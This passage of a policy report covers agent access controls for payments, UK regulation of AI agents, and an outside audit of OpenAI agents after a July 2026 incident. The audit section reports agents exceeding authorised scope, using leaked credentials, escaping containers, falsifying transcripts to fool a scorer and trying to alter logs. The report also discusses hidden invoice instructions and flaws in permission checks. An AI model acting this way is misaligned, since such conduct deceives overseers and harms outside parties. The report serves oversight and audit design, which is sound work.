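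IMDA is more permissive than the agencies. It advises caution with financial transactions, but its case studies include an agent that pays salaries. On a strict reading of the agencies' advice, a company should not use an agent for that job in 2026. The agencies' guidance has no legal force, and many companies will probably decide that the savings justify more risk than they would accept.

### An agent that pays invoices

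Suppose a building company receives 300 invoices a week by email, worth about £90,000 in total, and wants an agent to pay them every Friday. The agent must read each invoice, compare it with the purchase order and the delivery record, and send the payment.

The company first gives the agent its own identity. It enters the agent in a central register, names the head of accounts as the person responsible, and issues a cryptographic key that no other agent or employee uses. The agent uses this key to prove its identity when it contacts the payment system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusing any agent or key missing from the register, and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. IMDA adds that the records should show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular person.

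The identity alone gives the agent no access. On Friday morning the head of accounts authorises the week's run, and a separate server issues a credential that allows the agent to read the invoice mailbox, look up orders and deliveries, and pay up to £100,000 in total. The credential expires when the run ends, or at 1 p.m. at the latest. The payment system checks it on every request.

An allow-list then limits which actions the agent can take with that credential. The agent cannot take any action missing from the list, whereas a list of forbidden actions permits anything its writer forgot to include. Here, the agent can pay an existing supplier, but it has no tool for adding a supplier or changing bank details. The payment tool accepts only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. It looks up the account details itself and rejects the number of any invoice it has already paid.

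The fourth limit is approval. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, because they are hard to recover. It also describes a lighter arrangement in which people approve only payments above a set amount. The building company sets this threshold at £2,000. The payment system, rather than the agent, decides which payments need approval, and it holds them until a member of staff has checked the invoice against the order and approved the payment.

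The payment system and the other tools record every request, including refused ones, in a log that the agent cannot change. After three refusals in an hour, the company's software cancels the credential and alerts the head of accounts. Cancelling the credential matters more than shutting down the model, because payments may still be in the queue and sub-agents may still be running. The company also needs staff who can pay invoices by hand while the agent is off. IMDA warns that people may lose such skills once agents take over routine work.

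The limits stop different errors, and each leaves a gap:

| Error | What stops it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an invoice tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details | The allow-list, which has no such action | An employee might fall for the same email |
| The agent reads £1,250.00 as £125,000 | The £100,000 ceiling and the approval rule | A smaller misreading, such as £125 as £1,250 |
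| The agent tries to pay an invoice twice | The payment tool's check on invoice numbers | A second copy of the invoice with a new number |
| A thief copies the credential and tries it on Saturday | The expiry time | Use of the copy during Friday's run |
| The agent repeatedly tries actions outside its task | The refusals, and then the automatic stop | A harmful action the allow-list permits |

A false £900 invoice from a genuine supplier passes every limit if the order and delivery records look right. The agent then has permission to make a payment it should not make, and only a later audit is likely to find it.

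An agent can also err by bypassing its own permissions. Suppose it cannot match an invoice, searches a shared folder for an explanation and finds an employee's password. If it logs in as that employee, the payment system applies the employee's limits. To prevent this, the company has to remove stray passwords and protect staff accounts, which has little to do with how it configured the agent. In July, OpenAI's agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials in much the same way.

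Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, already runs a payroll agent with controls of this kind, according to IMDA's case study. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may access and the maximum amount it may transfer. A hardware-protected part of the system checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't permit. That part also holds the salaries and bank details, while the agent works with reference numbers, so an attacker who hijacks the agent cannot steal bank details from it. IMDA describes the risk of a leak from the agent as "eliminated by design". That is plausible for the agent, but the protected hardware and its software become a very valuable target for attackers.

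### How the limits fail

Companies often skip the first step. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post on agent security, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents. If the invoice agent logs in as the head of accounts, it can do everything that person can, and its payments appear in the log under that person's name. Sharing one login among several agents causes a related problem. At OpenAI, a shared login let agents write to the package service they turned into a message board.

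Credentials that last for months are another shortcut. Many work for anyone who holds a copy, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials and point to an existing method, DPoP, that ties a credential to a key the holder must prove it has. With DPoP, a thief who copied the building company's credential on Friday morning could not use it without also stealing the agent's key.

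People check approval requests less carefully when they receive many of them. If the building company required consent for all 300 invoices and each took two minutes to check properly, the checks would take ten hours a week. Staff would soon approve invoices without checking them. NIST compares this with an attack in which criminals send a victim login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. It adds that an agent able to ask its user for more information may also ask for passwords, which would let it act as the user.

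IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. These numbers are useful but ambiguous, because a reviewer who rejects almost nothing may be approving without reading or may be supervising an agent that makes few mistakes. A company could tell the difference by occasionally adding a false invoice to the review queue and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

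Fewer and better requests would help more. Tencent's coding agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and each approval lasts for one session. Users can permanently approve a type of command for a project, although the software asks again if a later version looks suspicious. The agent also explains complicated commands in plain language before a user approves them. Some AI companies are working on "flight plans", in which a person approves the plan for a whole task in advance. This reduces interruptions, but it brings back the problem that nobody can fully predict what the agent will need.

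Software that enforces a limit can also have flaws that let an attacker get past it without persuading the agent to ignore a rule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent whose system remembers earlier permission decisions instead of checking each request. An attacker takes over a connected scheduling tool, uses the remembered permissions to reach account functions, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

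An agent may find such a flaw without an attacker's help. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up abandoned credentials to gain more access. Security staff have traditionally designed permissions for employees, most of whom, unlike OpenAI's agents, do not search for other ways in when they are denied access.

Companies can look for some of these flaws before release. In another of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel tested whether a property developer's agent withheld data from employees who were not supposed to see it. Knovel logged in through seven accounts and asked indirect questions about business areas that the account in use was not cleared for. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. Such tests can miss leaks that the tester does not think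 to look for.

### Several controls, and what they cost

The usual safeguard is to use several controls, so that a single failure does not let the agent exceed its limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise overlapping layers, separate environments for high-risk agents, and several independent monitoring systems that check one another.

Three controls that each miss a given bad action one time in ten would all miss it one time in 1,000 if their failures were unrelated, but in practice the failures may well be related. If the credential server, the allow-list and the log all trust the same administrator account, anyone who takes over that account defeats all three. Even with a chance of one in 1,000 per attempt, an agent that made 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Agents can make that many attempts quickly, so a control that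 stops the agent after a few refusals adds more protection than another filter that lets it keep trying.

Layers of controls slow work down and make agents less useful. When Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced coding agents in October 2025, it limited them to its own employees and lower-risk systems, and barred them from connecting to outside tools. IMDA reports that as GovTech prepared to extend the agents to other agencies and outside tools, it dropped a complicated containment arrangement that had put developers off, and used sandboxes built into the coding tools instead. It also let users run some commands inside a sandbox without approval each time. These changes did not necessarily make the agents less safe, since a good sandbox protects better than a tired reviewer, but they show that an organisation can keep only as many controls as its developers will tolerate.

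Stability Solutions, which makes data verification software, has staff read outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent sees them. This filters out many attacks but also removes much of the benefit of an agent that can answer at any hour. The company expects to drop the check as the agent improves. Dayos gave up automation for the riskiest tenth of its IT requests and still saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old ticketing system. Its results suggest that a company can keep most of the benefit if its risky tasks are few and easy to separate. Invoice processing is harder to divide this way because every invoice ends in a payment.

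The company that deploys an agent pays for all of these controls, but some of the damage they prevent would fall on suppliers, customers or unrelated parties such as Hugging Face. Voluntary guidance does little to correct this imbalance. It has more force where a regulator already holds firms responsible for failures in their systems, as in UK finance.

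## UK regulators apply existing law to firms that use agents

The UK has no statute written for AI agents. Its regulators apply existing law to firms that use agents, so a bank or a shop is responsible for what its agent does, much as it would be for an employee. Unlike Singapore's framework, these laws are binding, and regulators can fine firms that break them.

### The regulators' joint position

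Four regulators coordinate this work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications. On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for an individual, for instance by shopping or managing money. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers how existing law and regulation apply to these agents and what each regulator is already doing.

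Under this approach, an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the firm that deploys it. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). On 9 March, the CMA gave businesses practical steps for deploying agents. The research published with that guidance argues that greater autonomy "also brings greater responsibility", according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026).

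If a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a discount ends tonight when it runs all month, consumer law still applies to the shop, even though no employee wrote the message. If the assistant also arranges credit for the purchase, the FCA may take an interest. Data protection law covers the assistant's record of the customer's address and past orders. The DRCF's discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) makes the same point using a retail assistant, which Lewis Silkin notes could concern all four DRCF regulators at once.

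That paper was expressly not a statement of policy. The regulators took a firmer position in a joint letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers, which the DRCF (2026) published on 16 November. In it they set out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. Neither the statement nor the letter creates a legal duty, so a firm has to check each regulator's own rules to find its obligations. Of the regulators, the FCA has explained in the most detail how its rules apply to agents.

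### What the FCA expects

The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November, addressing it to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

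A regulated firm has to show that it understands how much autonomy its system has, what risks the system creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company built the system. IMDA's advice to settle responsibilities by contract still makes sense for a UK bank, which may want to recover its losses from the supplier, but the contract does not transfer the bank's regulatory duty to the supplier.

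A bank might use an agent to keep customers out of overdraft by moving money from their savings. To show how much autonomy the agent has, the bank would probably need to list the accounts it can read, the transfers it can make and the decisions it can take without asking the customer. The risks include an early withdrawal that costs the customer interest, and a fault that causes the same error in 50,000 accounts overnight. Real-time control presumably includes a way to stop the agent and any transfers it has queued. As a stress test, the bank might check what happens when the payment system goes down and the agent keeps retrying.

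The bank must also meet the Consumer Duty, an existing FCA rule that requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm, keep them properly informed and help them towards their financial goals. What counts as foreseeable changes with events. A bank would now find it much harder than before July 2026 to argue that nobody could expect an agent to pick up a stray password and use it to get around a limit.

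The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send agents of their own. A bank has to work out:

- how it can tell that it is dealing with an agent
- which consents the customer has given
- what the agent is allowed to do
- how the customer can get help if something goes wrong.

It should then consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities it would take on by accepting them.

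It is hard to say who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's instructions. Suppose a customer tells her agent to book a flight for under £300, and the agent pays £480. UK payment rules generally make a bank refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. She authorised the agent but not this payment, and if the agent logged in with her credentials, the bank saw nothing unusual. She could blame the bank or the company that supplied the agent, and both could blame her instructions. The separate identities and narrow credentials that NIST is studying would help, because the bank could read the £300 limit from the credential and refuse the payment. Until such credentials are common, a cautious bank may turn agents away.

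Businesses that provide payment services, credit broking or financial advice may need the FCA's authorisation, even if they call themselves technology providers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that companies could come within financial regulation as their systems acquire new abilities. An ordinary software update could cause this. For example, an assistant that explains loans in March and submits applications in April may have become a credit broker. The FCA accepts that some products will need authorisation at launch and that others may need it later as they evolve. It therefore plans ongoing assessments of agent services, including how they change, which partly resembles a behavioural audit.

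The FCA says it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation, but notes that Parliament sets the list of activities the FCA regulates. If an agent does something harmful with people's money that isn't on the list, the FCA cannot add it.

*AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), updated on 1 December, offers firms more practical help. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision and from schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's support. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026), published on 30 November, reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. A "policy sprint" on agents, for firms, policymakers and technology providers, is still to come.

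### The ICO's enquiries and call for evidence

The FCA's guidance concerns products that people use, but the ICO has also asked about tests. On 8 October it announced that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, about recent tests and deployments of agents. The ICO said that in some of the reported cases agents had bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels, and that some had reached external systems such as Hugging Face. Stan reports no accusation that any of the four broke the law.

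The ICO had announced no findings from these enquiries by early December. An enquiry is a much milder step than a formal investigation, such as the one the ICO has opened into xAI's chatbot Grok. But the enquiries suggest that the ICO considers a developer's internal tests to be within its remit when they may involve people's data.

On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on how data protection law should apply to agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document organised around six themes, including data security, automated decisions and purpose limitation. Under each theme, the ICO describes the problem, sets out what it expects of organisations, and lists the evidence it wants. The document is not binding, but companies can read those expectations as a preview of how the ICO interprets the law.

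Purpose limitation is probably the most awkward of these for agents. It bars an organisation from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. An assistant that searches an inbox for a supplier's address might also come across a colleague's sick note. A person would usually ignore the note, but an agent may keep it in its working text and use it in a later task. Least privilege reduces the problem by keeping the agent out of most of the inbox, but purpose limitation also restricts what the agent may do with data it has permission to read.

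The ICO's 30 requests for evidence cover six-part identifiers for agents, tamper-evident logs (in which an auditor can detect any later change), and session isolation, which keeps material from one task out of another. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, asks whether the technical protocols that agents now use can supply this evidence. In the July incident, agents shared files across separate runs and some tried to alter their logs, which shows why the ICO would want such evidence.

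The call closed on 20 November. The answers will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The code has not been published yet. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on AI in online advertising published on 13 November, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions among the ICO's next steps. The report is the most concrete product so far of the ICO's work on agents this autumn, but it covers only one industry.

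### The case for existing law

The main advantage of relying on existing law is speed. The FCA published its guidance about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the duties behind the guidance already applied to banks' agents. Parliament would have needed much longer to pass an act, and would have had to define an agent. A rule against causing foreseeable harm to customers doesn't require that definition. It applies equally to harm caused by an agent, conventional software or a careless employee, so a firm can't avoid the rule by relabelling its product.

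Some evidence suggests that the ICO can get AI developers to change their practices without new powers. In 2025 it set up a programme to supervise 11 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most agents run. It chose them based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. It paused its work on xAI because of the Grok investigation. The other ten, including OpenAI, Google and China's DeepSeek, have made or promised changes.

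Some of the changes are modest. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users and Apple said it would add details to its privacy documents. The ICO also reports tougher checks on developers' safeguards, and is monitoring whether the companies do what they promised. But the programme dealt with how companies handle data for their models, so it is weak evidence that the same methods would make a developer seal a test environment properly.

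### Where existing law falls short

Existing law applies more easily to a firm that deploys agents than to a developer testing an unreleased model, because most of it protects customers. OpenAI's agents were not selling anything, advising anyone or moving a consumer's money when they attacked Hugging Face, so the Consumer Duty would not have applied, OpenAI would not have needed FCA authorisation, and consumer law would not have helped much.

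Data protection law comes closest to covering agents that exceed their authorised scope. The ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate", and its *Innovation opportunities* calls compliance a minimum threshold for all developers and deployers. But the law applies only to personal data. In July the agents copied four private code repositories, which may contain little or no personal data, and rows from private datasets, which may contain a good deal. Neither was authorised, but the ICO's powers might cover only the copying of the dataset rows. They would mostly not cover the 15,000 edits to a German wiki.

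The ICO also has limited reach over companies based abroad. UK data protection law mainly covers their work when it is connected with a UK office, with offering services to people in the UK or with monitoring those people's behaviour. OpenAI has many British customers, but a hacking test on its own research systems was not part of any service to them.

The criminal law on hacking is a poor alternative. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the basic offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intended to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised. An agent is not a person in law, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

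Even when data protection law clearly applies, it can be hard to tell which company is responsible. The law gives most duties to the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer to a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. The ICO lists this difficulty among the new risks of agents, and asked about it again in its call for evidence. Suppose a law firm asks an agent to prepare for a hearing, and the agent looks up the opposing party's medical history. The firm never asked for the records, and the developer, which shaped the agent's behaviour, knew nothing of the case. The agent itself cannot be a controller. The firm would probably be responsible, since it chose to use the agent and gave it the task. The UK approach is meant to produce this result, but it leaves the developer, which is best placed to correct the agent's behaviour, with less reason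 to do so.

Regulators have themselves expressed doubts about the current rules. In April the DRCF (2026) published lessons from discussions with firms about agents. According to the summary in MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), problems with agents were outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control. The firms wanted regulators to coordinate, and to write rules based on outcomes and tied to different levels of autonomy. On 6 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules as agents entered banking. The FCA's November guidance may therefore reflect what it could do with its present powers, not necessarily all it thinks consumers need.

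The ICO also acknowledged in October that current ways of training foundation models make it technically hard to comply with data protection law, and said it was "proactively raising these boundaries of the law with Government". This concerns training data and is not an admission that the law cannot handle agents. The UK Government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*, another call for evidence, recognises that agentic AI highlights tensions with existing data regulation, and asks what they are.

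A short new act could close some of these gaps, for example by making developers responsible for containing agents under test, whatever kind of data the agents reach. Legislation would take time and might become outdated, and it would add little to the duties banks and shops already have. The case for it is much stronger for developers' own tests, where outsiders also have the least information. The ICO can demand documents once it suspects a breach, but no UK law routinely requires a developer to let outsiders examine what its agents did.

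## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, and proposals for compulsory audits

After the July incident, OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August. Their investigation is probably the most detailed behavioural audit of AI agents so far, but OpenAI decided what they could see and publish. Some legislators want compulsory audits.

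### Records and methods

The main records OpenAI gave the investigators were a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full recorded reasoning. The board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

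At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could easily miss agents that used the board without attacking anyone. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. To check this set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. METR estimates that the agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts have gaps, so the investigators had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

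The investigators corrected some mistakes during the extra visits. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts and checked selected passages by hand, because people could not have read them all in six days. Many transcripts run to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. If each had three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours per transcript and about a century of working time for the whole set. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000.

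### What the investigators found

METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to understand the scorer, the program that graded their tests. It based this partly on a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The analysis software classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. These percentages are rough because the two motives overlap and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely.

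The agents also took risks for one another. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had seen the flag before exploiting the intended weakness. Agents that had already seen it thought they had little to lose, and others pressed them to try experiments that might ruin their own tests. Some left scripts that would post to the board when the scorer opened the flag file. One script captured the start of the command that runs the scorer. A lone agent could not have learned this, because each agent stops running before the scoring begins. An auditor who tested each agent separately would therefore have missed some of what the group could do.

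METR also reports that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Many recognised that they were exceeding their authorised scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

To find out whether agents understood this, the investigators ran automated checks on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. They found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. This is strong evidence that misunderstanding was not the usual cause, but finding no such agent in a random sample of 30 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

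Agents falsified some of the transcripts, which is the most worrying finding for auditors. In the most advanced method, an agent broke out of its container, the closed-off space where its commands ran, and replaced part of the system that ran them. The transcript could then show one command while the agent ran another. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

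OpenAI had reported that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI meant only changes to existing entries. METR found no successful change of that kind but could not rule one out. Agents gained administrator access to more of OpenAI's systems between 13 and 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July.

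### What the terms excluded

The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned changes. The period covered ran from 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator rights over the package service, to 13 July, when the agents lost access to Hugging Face.

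These dates are reasonable for a study of the attack, but they leave out most of the two months in which OpenAI could have prevented it. The investigators did not examine the message boards of May and early June. The alert of 27 June falls within the dates, but the staff's response to it was outside the agreed questions. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped the earlier board, and they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing from the days in between. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July was also out of scope.

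Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word for some of its most reassuring claims, including its estimate that current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. METR thinks the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that CrowdStrike validated key findings, which is some reassurance, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

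The investigators also could not establish how the behaviour arose in training. They did not examine whether the research model had indirectly influenced OpenAI's products, for example by generating training data for them. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used that model. It had the right to remove any non-public information, and it limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR states that OpenAI made no important cuts beyond those marked in the report.

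METR had wanted a broader inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it proposed in late July that AI companies systematically log cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions, and open the most serious to deeper investigation. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover three questions in METR's proposal: whether an incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents might do something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

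A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the US, and suggested that legislators consider making such investigations compulsory after sufficiently severe incidents. The description of the terms is fair, but OpenAI had no legal duty to admit anyone, and it supplied more data each time the investigators asked.

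### Audit duties in the states

California legislators considered compulsory audits two years before the incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June 2024 version of the bill. Starting in 2028, that version would have required developers to get a certificate from an outside auditor before using or releasing a model that cost more than $100 million to train. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. Developers would also have had to certify their compliance to the Division every year. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed later in 2024 provided for annual audits.

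The following year, California passed SB 53, which Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* (2025) describes as a more limited version of the vetoed bill. SB 53 has no audit requirement. New York's legislature included one in its RAISE Act, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

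Illinois then became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, the day before OpenAI resumed its tests. The law applies to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text from before the bill's final passage, requires each of these companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result.

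The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the task, including unredacted versions of the company's published safety documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These rules protect trade secrets and dangerous information, but they would seriously hinder an auditor who had to search thousands of agent transcripts. METR's investigators needed so much computing power for such a search that OpenAI had to raise its usage limits twice.

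The auditor's report goes first to the company. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it. The bill also exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that officials were expected to obtain one sometimes, though the bill gives them no clear right to do so.

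The audit's subject may be a bigger limitation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Public Act 104-0538*, the law as enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one possible route to such harm. The framework must also cover the internal use of models, so an Illinois auditor could probably ask how a company contains agents during tests.

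But the company writes the framework, so an auditor might find that a developer had complied with it despite a gap in monitoring. For example, the developer might monitor its internal coding agents as promised but run its hacking tests unmonitored, as OpenAI did in July. The auditor would have to judge whether the framework adequately addressed internal risks, and the bill gives little guidance on that. The bill also does not expressly require the auditor to read any agent's logs.

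Legislators have tended to pass the milder proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which covers developments up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. The Illinois audit requirement goes further than other states' laws and passed despite strong lobbying by the technology industry, although OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the opposition.

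### California's optional audits

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire one. Newsom signed both on 9 September.

SB 813 creates a system for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for these organisations, covering their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. The organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fees may not depend on the result. Each organisation must report once a year to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and governance, but need not disclose what it found at any particular company.

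Earlier versions of the bill gave companies a stronger incentive to volunteer for audits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a version under which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. This is probably safer for the public, since a company could otherwise have gained legal protection from a superficial audit.

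The legislature also weakened the bill in August. The amendments removed a proposed AI safety commission and minimum safety standards, and made clear that audits were optional. The software trade association BSA welcomed these changes but still considered a California-specific framework premature. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

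The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only auditors on a state register may sell audits that assess whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. The auditor gives its report to the company. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

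The two laws could still help other states by creating a pool of qualified auditors. But Illinois's audit duty begins on California's deadline for publishing its criteria, and a year before California's register becomes compulsory. The first Illinois auditors may start work before any state has checked their qualifications.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both private audits and government evaluators. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require large developers to undergo third-party audits. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also make rules on minimum quality standards. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as the FRONTIER Act,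 according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These evaluators could presumably watch risky tests as they happened and report directly to the government, whereas an Illinois auditor will visit for a yearly review and report to the company first. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the SAFE AI Act has become law.

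OpenAI supports several of these measures. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 for the company and noted its earlier support for Illinois's SB 315 and for independent audits proposed in Massachusetts. Lehane would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, with common rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. One national standard could make audits more rigorous, but it would also spare OpenAI from satisfying each state separately.

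### Auditors whom the company chooses

A company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one. The Illinois financial rules reduce this risk but do not remove it, because an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee does not depend on the result.

METR took no fee but still felt some pressure. It writes that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. These concerns influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The pressure arose because OpenAI could have refused access, so a legal right of access would remove much of it, even if the same three people did the work.

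Government evaluators would not need repeat business from the developers they assess. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. It also criticises the framework for requiring NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release but letting developers release them anyway if the centre misses its deadline. An understaffed centre would then provide little protection, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for qualified staff.

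Accreditation, as in the June 2024 version of SB 1047, falls between the two. The company still chooses its auditor, but a lenient auditor could lose its accreditation. That risk depends on the state finding out that an audit was lenient, which will be difficult if officials receive only redacted reports.

### More records than people can read

METR's investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts themselves, and a rule on independence would not have changed that. They relied on AI to select the evidence, and it made serious mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also could not fully check the more than a thousand pages of analysis that the agents produced.

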